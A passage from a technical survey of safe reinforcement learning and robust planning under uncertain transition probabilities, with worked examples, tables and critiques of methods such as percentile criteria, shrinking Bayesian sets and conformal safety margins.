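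For $\delta = 0.05$ and runs of up to 100 steps, $q$ is 0.9995, so the agent tries an unfamiliar action in these states at most about once in 20 runs. If it knows which states border forbidden ones, it can choose any action elsewhere, which speeds up learning.

#### The linear program with optimism and pessimism

Before each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities and puts an interval around each one. It then solves a version of the linear program over expected visits, in which $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is the sum of the half-widths of the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$:

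$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0,\;\tilde P}\;\; & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\big[r(s,a)+\varepsilon(s,a)\big] \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \sum_a x(s,a) = \mathbf{1}[s=s_0] + \sum_{s',a'} \tilde P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s, \\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\big[\hat P(\text{error} \mid s,a)+3\,\varepsilon(s,a)\big] \le \delta .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\hat P$ is the estimate, and $\tilde P$ can be any set of transition probabilities within the intervals. The program optimizes $\tilde P$ together with the policy, so the resulting probabilities favour the agent. This is deliberate here, although it was a flaw when the aim was to cover the worst case. The optimistic probabilities and the bonus $\varepsilon(s,a)$ on the reward encourage the agent to take actions it has rarely tried. Replacing the visits with expected numbers of transitions makes the program linear, as for interval MDPs.

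The safety constraint is pessimistic to make up for this. The immediate risk of an action can exceed its estimate by up to $\varepsilon(s,a)$. The true probabilities of the next states can differ from $\tilde P$ by up to $2\varepsilon(s,a)$ in total, and moving one unit of probability changes the error probability by at most 1. So adding $3\varepsilon(s,a)$ for every visit covers both errors.

If the program has no solution, the agent uses the safe starting policy. If all the intervals are correct, the true error probability is at most $\delta$ in every episode. Mazumdar and colleagues show that this bound holds in all $K$ planned episodes with probability at least $1-2w$, where the user chooses $w$.

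#### A test with five states

In the test, the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 or 3, where it can take a risky action or a safer one. The risky action in state 3 earns a reward of 4 but has an error probability of 0.8. With a limit of 0.5, the optimal policy earns 3.97 on average. With $T = 5$, the starting policy takes the safer action with probability 0.9.

If the starting policy chooses at random in state 1, its error probability in the model is only 0.087 and its reward is 2.32. The policy is this cautious because the formula assumes that every unfamiliar action causes an error and that every run lasts five steps.

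In the simulation, the error probability stayed below the limit in every episode and the gap to the optimal reward shrank. But the safety margin is large. With $w = 0.01$ and $K = 20{,}000$, a rough calculation from the printed interval formula suggests that the program has no solution for about the first 15,000 episodes, even though the model has only five states.

#### How restrictive the assumptions are

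Runs of bounded length cannot contain loops, because if a state could recur with positive probability, some policy could return to it any number of times. The theorem therefore does not cover the jamming door.

The assumptions also imply that a perfectly safe policy exists. An agent that always takes the known safe actions never enters a forbidden state, and because every run ends, it always reaches the goal. The agent therefore knows the limit is achievable and explores to earn more reward. The corridor example has no perfectly safe policy, since both corridors have some risk.

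One lemma in the paper is wrong, although the algorithm doesn't depend on it. It states that if no goal ends the run, the agent can still eventually reach an unsafe state with probability 1 when the probability of being in one at any given time is limited. The proof assumes the same positive risk at every step, as on an endless patrol. But if the agent can never leave an unsafe state, the probability of being in one cannot fall over time. Keeping it within a limit at every step therefore keeps the whole run's error probability within that limit.

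### Learning about a risk without taking it

An agent can sometimes learn about dangerous actions from a distance. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) considers a Mars rover that measures the terrain around it before driving there. The rover starts with a Bayesian belief, a probability distribution over possible terrains. By measuring the height of a square, it learns which moves into and out of that square will succeed.

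Many exploration algorithms assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. This is false for a rover that can drive down a steep slope but not back up. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a way back. If somebody recalls the rover at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$, it must be able to return home with at least a chosen probability $\ell$:

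$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr\nolimits^{P}[\text{the rover gets home from } S_T]\big] \ge \ell .$$

The average is over the possible terrains $P$ and the rover's outward journey. One return policy has to work for the whole belief. Suppose the way home is up in one possible terrain and left in another. A rover that doesn't know which terrain it is in may choose wrongly and never get home.

Deciding whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They replace the possible terrains with their average and subtract a correction at every step.

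The correction matters because the average model can be badly misleading. Suppose the way home crosses an unseen square with five equally likely heights, one of which is too steep to climb. The true probability of getting home is 0.8. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 independently of the others, so a rover that keeps trying always gets home. In reality, if the square is too steep, every attempt fails. The correction for this step is 0.32, so the estimated probability $v$ of getting home satisfies

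$$v = -0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2\,v ,$$

which gives $v = 0.6$. The estimate is safe but doubles the probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.4.

The rover first computes the best return policy from every state. It then solves a linear program to find the outward policy that explores most while keeping the corrected probability of return above $\ell$. Both steps are about as easy as planning in a known model, but the rover repeats them after every move.

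Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method with real height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, and it had 15,000 steps. They measured how much it learned by the reduction in entropy, which quantifies uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
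|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring a return probability of 0.98 in the average model, without the correction, worked just as badly. When the required probability was 1, the rover could not explore safely.

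These results show that safety and exploration don't always conflict. But the guarantee depends on the belief about the terrain, so a wrong prior can make a dangerous plan look safe. The guarantee also covers each plan separately, because the printed algorithm treats the rover's current position as its home every time it replans. Even if each plan meets a level of 0.98, the risks of successive plans can add up over the mission.

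#### Practising on similar states

Roderick and colleagues use similarity between states instead of remote measurements. In their example, a tightrope walker practises on a rope close to the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The agent knows which positions on the two ropes correspond. It also has an upper bound on the $L_1$ distance between their transition probabilities, so it can use data from the low rope to bound the probability of falling from the high one.

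The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous and starts with a safe set of states and actions. Within this set, the agent can reach any state from any other, and no permitted action can take it outside. It computes an optimistic policy for the task and follows it only after showing that the policy is safe. Until then, it looks for safe actions that provide the missing information.

To never take a dangerous action, however long it runs, the agent has to rule out some transitions completely. This requires a known lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. Suppose this bound is 0.01. After 299 attempts on the low rope without a fall, the walker can rule out falls there with 95% confidence. If the $L_1$ distance between the two ropes' transition probabilities is at most 0.01, the probability of a fall from the high rope is then at most 0.005, which is below the bound and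 so must be zero.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent takes no dangerous action at any point in its training. They also show that the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They compare the agent only with policies that can always return to the initial safe set. Without this condition, the agent might enter a safe area it could never leave and miss a better one elsewhere.

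Earlier methods with similar aims often used Gaussian processes, which predict an unknown function from nearby measurements. Roderick and colleagues point out that these methods assume deterministic transitions and that most of them explore as much as possible, whether or not that helps with the task.

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, address the wasted exploration with a stopping rule. Their agent first expands the region it predicts to be safe, then maximises reward within it. While expanding, it computes the best policy assuming the lowest plausible rewards inside the region and the highest plausible rewards outside. If that policy still stays inside, the agent stops expanding because a larger region would not increase its reward.

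### Regret and violations

Learning algorithms differ in how much reward they lose and in how they count violations. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in episode $k$, $P^*$ the true model, and $C^*$ the lowest expected cost of any policy that respects the limit in $P^*$. The regret after $K$ episodes is the total extra cost,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[C(\pi_k,P^*)-C^*\big].$$

If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average extra cost per episode goes to zero. In the corridor example, a robot with no information about the short corridor starts with an extra cost of 9.76 − 6.44 = 3.32 per run.

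The total violation can mean either of two sums:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R(\pi_k,P^*)-\delta\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\;R(\pi_k,P^*)-\delta\big\}.$$

Suppose the limit is 0.05, and the robot has an error probability of 0.10 in 500 episodes and zero in another 500. The sum on the left is 0, because the safe episodes offset the unsafe ones. The sum on the right is 25. The robot can therefore break the limit in half the episodes and still meet a guarantee that the left-hand sum is zero.

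Three algorithms for episodes of fixed length illustrate the trade-off. They limit expected total costs, which include error probabilities. In 2020, Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta analysed a purely optimistic linear program. Triple-Q (2022) adjusts a penalty for violations as it learns and doesn't estimate the transition probabilities. Like the linear program of Mazumdar and colleagues, DOPE (2022) combines optimism about rewards and transitions with pessimism about the limit.

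| Method | Regret after $K$ episodes | Violation | Known safe policy needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic linear program | Order $\sqrt K$ | Right-hand sum of order $\sqrt K$ | No |
| Triple-Q | Order $K^{4/5}$ | Left-hand sum at most zero for large $K$ | No |
| DOPE | Order $\sqrt K$ | None in any episode, with high probability | Yes |
| Mazumdar and colleagues | No bound proved | None in any episode, with high probability | Built from known safe actions |

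The rates leave out logarithmic factors and the size of the model. Mazumdar and colleagues list Triple-Q among the methods that avoid violations during learning, but its guarantee covers only the total violation.

Without a known safe policy, the optimistic program has to break the limit at first. If the total violation after $K$ episodes is $\sqrt K$, it would be 100 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode on average, but much of it could occur in the early episodes. Early violations may be acceptable in a simulator, where only the final policy matters, but on a real robot they count as much as later ones.

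DOPE's stricter guarantee comes with a regret bound that grows as the starting policy gets closer to the limit, because the agent then has less room to explore. In 2024, Kihyun Yu and colleagues reduced the bound by using tighter estimates of costs and rewards, while still allowing no violation in any episode. In 2025, Toshinori Kitamura, Arnob Ghosh and colleagues achieved regret of order $\sqrt K$ with the same guarantee for linear models, which describe states and actions by a list of features. Their method's computing time doesn't depend on the number of states, so it can handle much larger models.

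A limit that holds in every episode still allows some accidents, as shields do. If even one accident is unacceptable, the agent has to take only actions that carry no risk, as Roderick and colleagues' agent does.

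## What can replace the worst case when it is too pessimistic?

The worst case over a rectangular set can be too pessimistic because it can combine extreme transition probabilities that cannot occur together, as in the wet-floor example. A planner can avoid this by modelling how the probabilities depend on each other, or by requiring the limits to hold for most models instead of all of them.

### Ten steps with one slip probability

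Suppose a robot takes ten steps, and at each step its wheels slip with the same unknown probability $p$, between 0.2 and 0.8. On some steps a slip carries the robot towards a staircase and causes an error with probability 0.01. On the others the robot has to slide clear of a closing door, so an error occurs with probability 0.01 if it does not slip. If slips do harm on $h$ of the ten steps, the error probability is

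$$1-(1-0.01\,p)^{h}\,\big(1-0.01\,(1-p)\big)^{10-h}.$$

| Steps on which a slip helps | Worst case, rectangular set | Worst case, one shared $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.077 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

In the rectangular set, the worst case sets $p$ to 0.8 where slips do harm and 0.2 where they help, so every step has an error probability of 0.008. With a shared $p$ and five steps of each kind, a slippery floor makes half the steps more dangerous and the other half safer. The robot then stays within an error limit of 0.05, which it would exceed under the rectangular analysis. If the same extreme value of $p$ is worst on every step, the rectangular set is no more pessimistic than a shared $p$.

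The lower figures hold only if $p$ stays the same for the whole run. Under dynamic nature, where $p$ can change at each step, the figure rises back to 0.077.

Grand-Clément describes a compromise called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", in which nature may depart from the nominal model at most $k$ times per run. With a nominal $p$ of 0.5 and $k = 2$, the worst case is 0.055. The planner can solve this problem by adding the number of past departures to the state. But the best policy then depends on that number, so the robot has to detect when nature has departed from the model, and it normally observes only the next state.

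### Links between states that change nothing

In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) link the transition probabilities of different states through shared factors. Each factor is an unknown distribution over next states, and the transition probabilities for each action in each state are a known mixture of these factors. The worst case is taken over all the factors, which can vary independently, but changing one affects every state that uses it. Goyal and Grand-Clement give an efficient algorithm for this kind of uncertainty set and, in two numerical examples, find better policies than with an s-rectangular set.

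The 2026 notes by Grand-Clément qualify this result. If costs do not depend on the next state, the version of a factor with the highest expected future cost is the worst one for every state that uses it. Every stationary policy therefore has the same worst case in the factor set as in the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The 2018 model meets this condition, so its improvement must come from the particular sets compared, not from the links between states. If costs do depend on the next state, the links matter, but evaluating even a fixed policy is NP-hard with a single factor.

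### Parametric models and lists of environments

In a parametric model, a few unknown numbers determine all the transition probabilities, as $p$ does for the ten steps. Such a model is best justified when physics or engineering explains how the probabilities are linked. The planner can then exclude impossible combinations of probabilities, and needs less data because a trial at any step provides information about every step. For Hoeffding intervals with a half-width of 0.05 and an overall failure rate of 0.05, one shared probability requires 738 trials, while ten separate probabilities require 1,199 each, or 11,990 in total.

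A shared parameter also lets the planner hedge. In an example by Grand-Clément, slightly simplified here, a run starts in room A or room B with equal probability and ends after one action. In A, the best action earns $1-p$ on average. In B, a cautious action earns 0 and a bold one earns $2p-1$. The value of $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If nature could choose separately for each room, it would pick $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B, and the planner could guarantee only 0. With a shared $p$, the planner can take the bold action half the time, which earns $p-\tfrac12$ in B. The average over both rooms is then

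$$\tfrac12\big[(1-p)+(p-\tfrac12)\big]=\tfrac14,$$

whatever $p$ is. If the run were certain to start in B, the planner should always be cautious. The best action in B therefore depends on where else the run might have started, which dynamic programming ignores.

The guarantee is as strong as for a rectangular set, since the limits hold for every value of the parameter, but it is harder to compute because the worst value can lie in the middle of the range. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an unknown probability $p$ governs which of two states comes next, and the planner incurs a cost for each wrong prediction. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees a cost of at most 3.33. A policy that observes one outcome and then assumes that outcome is the more common one guarantees at most 2.66. The second policy's worst case is $p=0.5$, so a planner who checked only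 $p=0$ and $p=1$ would underestimate its cost as 0.63.

A finite list of models works well when the environment takes one of several distinct forms, such as when a robot carries one of three possible loads. Checking a policy is easy because the planner can compute its cost and error probability in each model, but finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, as Kitamura and colleagues proved. The guarantee covers only the listed models, so a list that stands for a continuous range leaves out the values in between. In the ten-step example, however, changing $p$ by 0.01 changes the error probability by at most 0.001. With five steps of each kind, a list of 31 values spaced 0.02 apart has a worst-case error probability of 0.0489. Every value in between is within 0.01 of a listed one, so its error probability is at most 0.0499, which is still below 0.05.

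### Limits that hold for most models

Erick Delage and Shie Mannor (2010) proposed the percentile criterion. The planner starts with a prior distribution over models, updates it with data, and looks for the policy with the best result that holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under the updated belief. For limits on both cost and error, the corresponding condition is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{P}\big[\,C(\pi,P)\le\kappa \;\text{ and }\; R(\pi,P)\le\delta\,\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

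Both limits have to hold in the same model. If each holds with probability 0.95, the probability that both hold may be only 0.90.

Suppose slips do harm on all ten steps, the limit is 0.075, and the planner considers all values of $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8 equally likely. The worst case of 0.077 exceeds the limit, but the robot stays within it for every $p$ up to 0.777. Those values have a 96% probability under the planner's belief, so a planner with $\varepsilon=0.05$ can accept the policy. The best argument for this criterion is that a few extreme and unlikely models are no longer enough to rule out a policy. However, the criterion does not limit how badly the policy may do in the excluded models. With $\varepsilon=0$, it becomes the robust worst case, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes.

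The main difficulty is computation, since Delage and Mannor proved that the general problem is NP-hard. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates it with rectangular sets. If a set contains 95% of the belief, a policy that respects the limits throughout the set meets the criterion, but this brings back some of the pessimism. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor also derived an approximation for Dirichlet priors, a standard family of priors for transition probabilities, and its error shrinks as data accumulate. The approximate problem is still not convex, though general search methods found useful solutions. Moldovan and Abbeel warn that the safety guarantees in an earlier version from 2007 are accurate only when there is little uncertainty about the transitions.

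#### Testing on sampled models

A planner that can sample models from the belief, or from a collection of real environments, can test candidate policies on them. If a policy breaks a limit in more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all models, the probability that it meets the limits in $N$ independently sampled models is below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $M$ candidates chosen in advance, the chance that any such policy passes every test is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With 1,000 candidates and $\varepsilon=0.05$, 194 sampled models keep this chance below 5%.

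This method, a simple form of scenario optimisation, needs no rectangularity or convexity, and ordinary algorithms can evaluate each policy in each sampled model. But the number of samples grows quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the planner needs 9,899 models. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes data-driven methods of this kind as often conservative and as needing large samples for high confidence. The guarantee is also an average over environments. The probability that the policy breaks a limit in a new environment is at most $\varepsilon$, but a robot that stays in an environment where its policy breaks a limit will keep breaking it.

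### Why the average model is not enough

Planning for the average of the possible models is much easier, because the average is an ordinary MDP, but it can give an unsafe policy. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two models, each with probability 0.5, and a policy that always repeats the same action. The policy is safe in the average model but unsafe under the belief. As with the Mars rover and the unseen square, this can happen because the average model treats repeated attempts as independent, although in each possible model they either all succeed or all fail.

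The average model can also overstate a risk. Suppose the probability of an accident on each lap of a patrol is either 0 or 0.02, with equal probability. Over 100 laps, the true error probability is 0.43, but the average model, with 0.01 per lap, gives 0.63.

Averaging the possible models is correct if a new one is drawn at every step, because then only the average transition probabilities matter, as Grand-Clément proves. If one model is drawn for the whole run, a robot's failure makes a bad model more likely, and averaging does not account for this. Solving the problem exactly is then intractable in general, even with two possible models.

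### Bayesian sets that shrink during operation

A planner can also start with the worst case and relax it as the robot learns. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) applies this idea to a surveillance aircraft that moves between locations. Each location has one of a few known types of threat, but the aircraft does not know which. After every observation, it updates the probability of each type at that location and drops types that are now too unlikely. Once one type is likely enough, it drops all the others. It plans for the worst case among the types that remain.

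In the first simulation, the aircraft spent 2,000 steps on a grid of 12 locations with three types of threat. Choi and Li compared it with a planner that always assumed the most likely type and with a robust planner that never dropped any type. The table gives averages over 100 runs. An exposure means a threat detects the aircraft.

| Planner | Reward from observations | Exposures | Total reward |
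|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking sets | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Most likely type | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Fixed robust set | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

The fixed set was worse than the shrinking sets on both safety and reward, because identifying the threat lets the aircraft choose a better way to observe it. Choi and Li note that their set-up rewards planners for identifying threats correctly. In all their experiments, the transition probabilities were known, and the unknown type affected only the observations and exposures. The results therefore do not show how well the method handles uncertain transitions, although the theory allows for them.

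As long as every location's true type is still in its set, the expected discounted value in the environment where the aircraft is flying is at least the worst case the planner computed. Exposures count only as penalties in the reward, so this guarantee does not limit their probability.

A true type dropped by mistake never returns. For example, if the aircraft settles on a type once that type's probability reaches 0.99, the chance of a mistake is up to 1% per location and up to 12% over 12 locations, even when the prior is correct. Choi and Li acknowledge that shrinking a set to the wrong type can permanently bias the policy.

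### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to bound the next one. Suppose a planner has measured how far a robot strayed from its predicted path in each of 100 planning problems. If the next problem comes from the same distribution, its deviation is equally likely to have any rank among the 101. With probability at least 0.90, it is therefore no larger than the 91st smallest of the 100 measured deviations. This works for any distribution, but 100 problems cannot give a bound that is guaranteed to hold with probability above about 0.99.

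In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) use this distance as a safety margin. They enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal region by that amount, then plan with the nominal model. The method works with any planning algorithm and doesn't require estimating transition probabilities.

The method was calibrated on 100 problems for each simulated system, then tested on 100 new ones. A quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances completed about 80% of its planned tasks when the required level was 30%, and all of them when it was 90%. Plans based on the nominal model alone succeeded in about 55% of cases. As the required level rose, the planner found plans for fewer problems.

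Natraj and colleagues state that the guarantee holds on average over planning problems, not for each one. With a required level of 90%, a robot could fail every time in one building out of ten. The failure rate can also exceed 10% among the problems for which the planner finds a plan. If it finds plans for only half the problems, up to 20% of those plans could fail without violating the theorem. The proof uses the largest deviation over all plans that work in the nominal model, whereas the experiments approximate this maximum with ten plans per problem.

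Ma, Kantaros and colleagues start from a neural network that predicts the next state. They put conformal bounds around its predictions for each step and check whether the resulting regions avoid all unsafe states. Training the network and the policy together keeps these regions small. In each of seven simulated environments, they calibrated the bounds on 1,000 runs and checked safety on another 2,000. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they could verify safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. For simulated drones, two of the competing methods had guarantees of similar length, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

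This guarantee is an average over starting states. With the settings in the experiments, its lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

$$\left(v-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 2000}}\right)\times 0.90\times 0.95,$$

where $v$ is the share of the 2,000 runs that pass the check. Even if all of them pass, the bound is only 0.83, so these settings could never certify an error probability below 0.17. The theorem also assumes that the conformal bounds hold with probability 0.90 from every single starting state, whereas conformal prediction provides this only on average. Subtracting 0.10 instead of multiplying by 0.90 removes the need for the stronger assumption. When nearly all runs pass, this hardly changes the result.

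### The case for keeping the worst case

Percentile criteria, sampled models and conformal methods all depend on a distribution over models or environments, and that distribution can be wrong too. The choice of prior matters most for rare errors, because there are few data on them. Suppose a robot has completed 100 laps without an accident. A planner who started out considering every accident probability equally likely is now 95% sure that the probability is below 0.029 per lap. Another planner with the same data, who started out 90% sure that accidents were impossible, is now 99.9% sure of it, so the 95% bound is zero. The exact 95% bound for 100 error-free trials is 0.030 and requires no prior.

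Sampling has a similar weakness. A margin that Natraj and colleagues calibrate in offices has no guarantee in hospitals, and data from a single building are not enough to test whether the distribution over buildings was right. An average guarantee can suit a manufacturer with thousands of robots in different places, but the owner of one building cannot use it to determine whether the robot is safe there.

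Worst-case planning also needs correct assumptions, because the true model must be in the uncertainty set. But if the set comes from trials on the system itself, these assumptions concern only that system, and further trials can test them.

A worst case over a shared parameter needs no prior, but it can be too low if the parameter is not shared. In the ten-step example, suppose the dangerous steps are on tiles, where the robot slips with probability 0.8, and the others are on carpet, where it slips with probability 0.2. The error probability is then 0.077, as in the rectangular analysis, rather than the 0.049 obtained with a shared parameter. A planner who is unsure whether the parameter is shared can allow the two slip probabilities to differ by a limited amount. If they may differ by at most 0.1, the worst-case error probability is 0.054.
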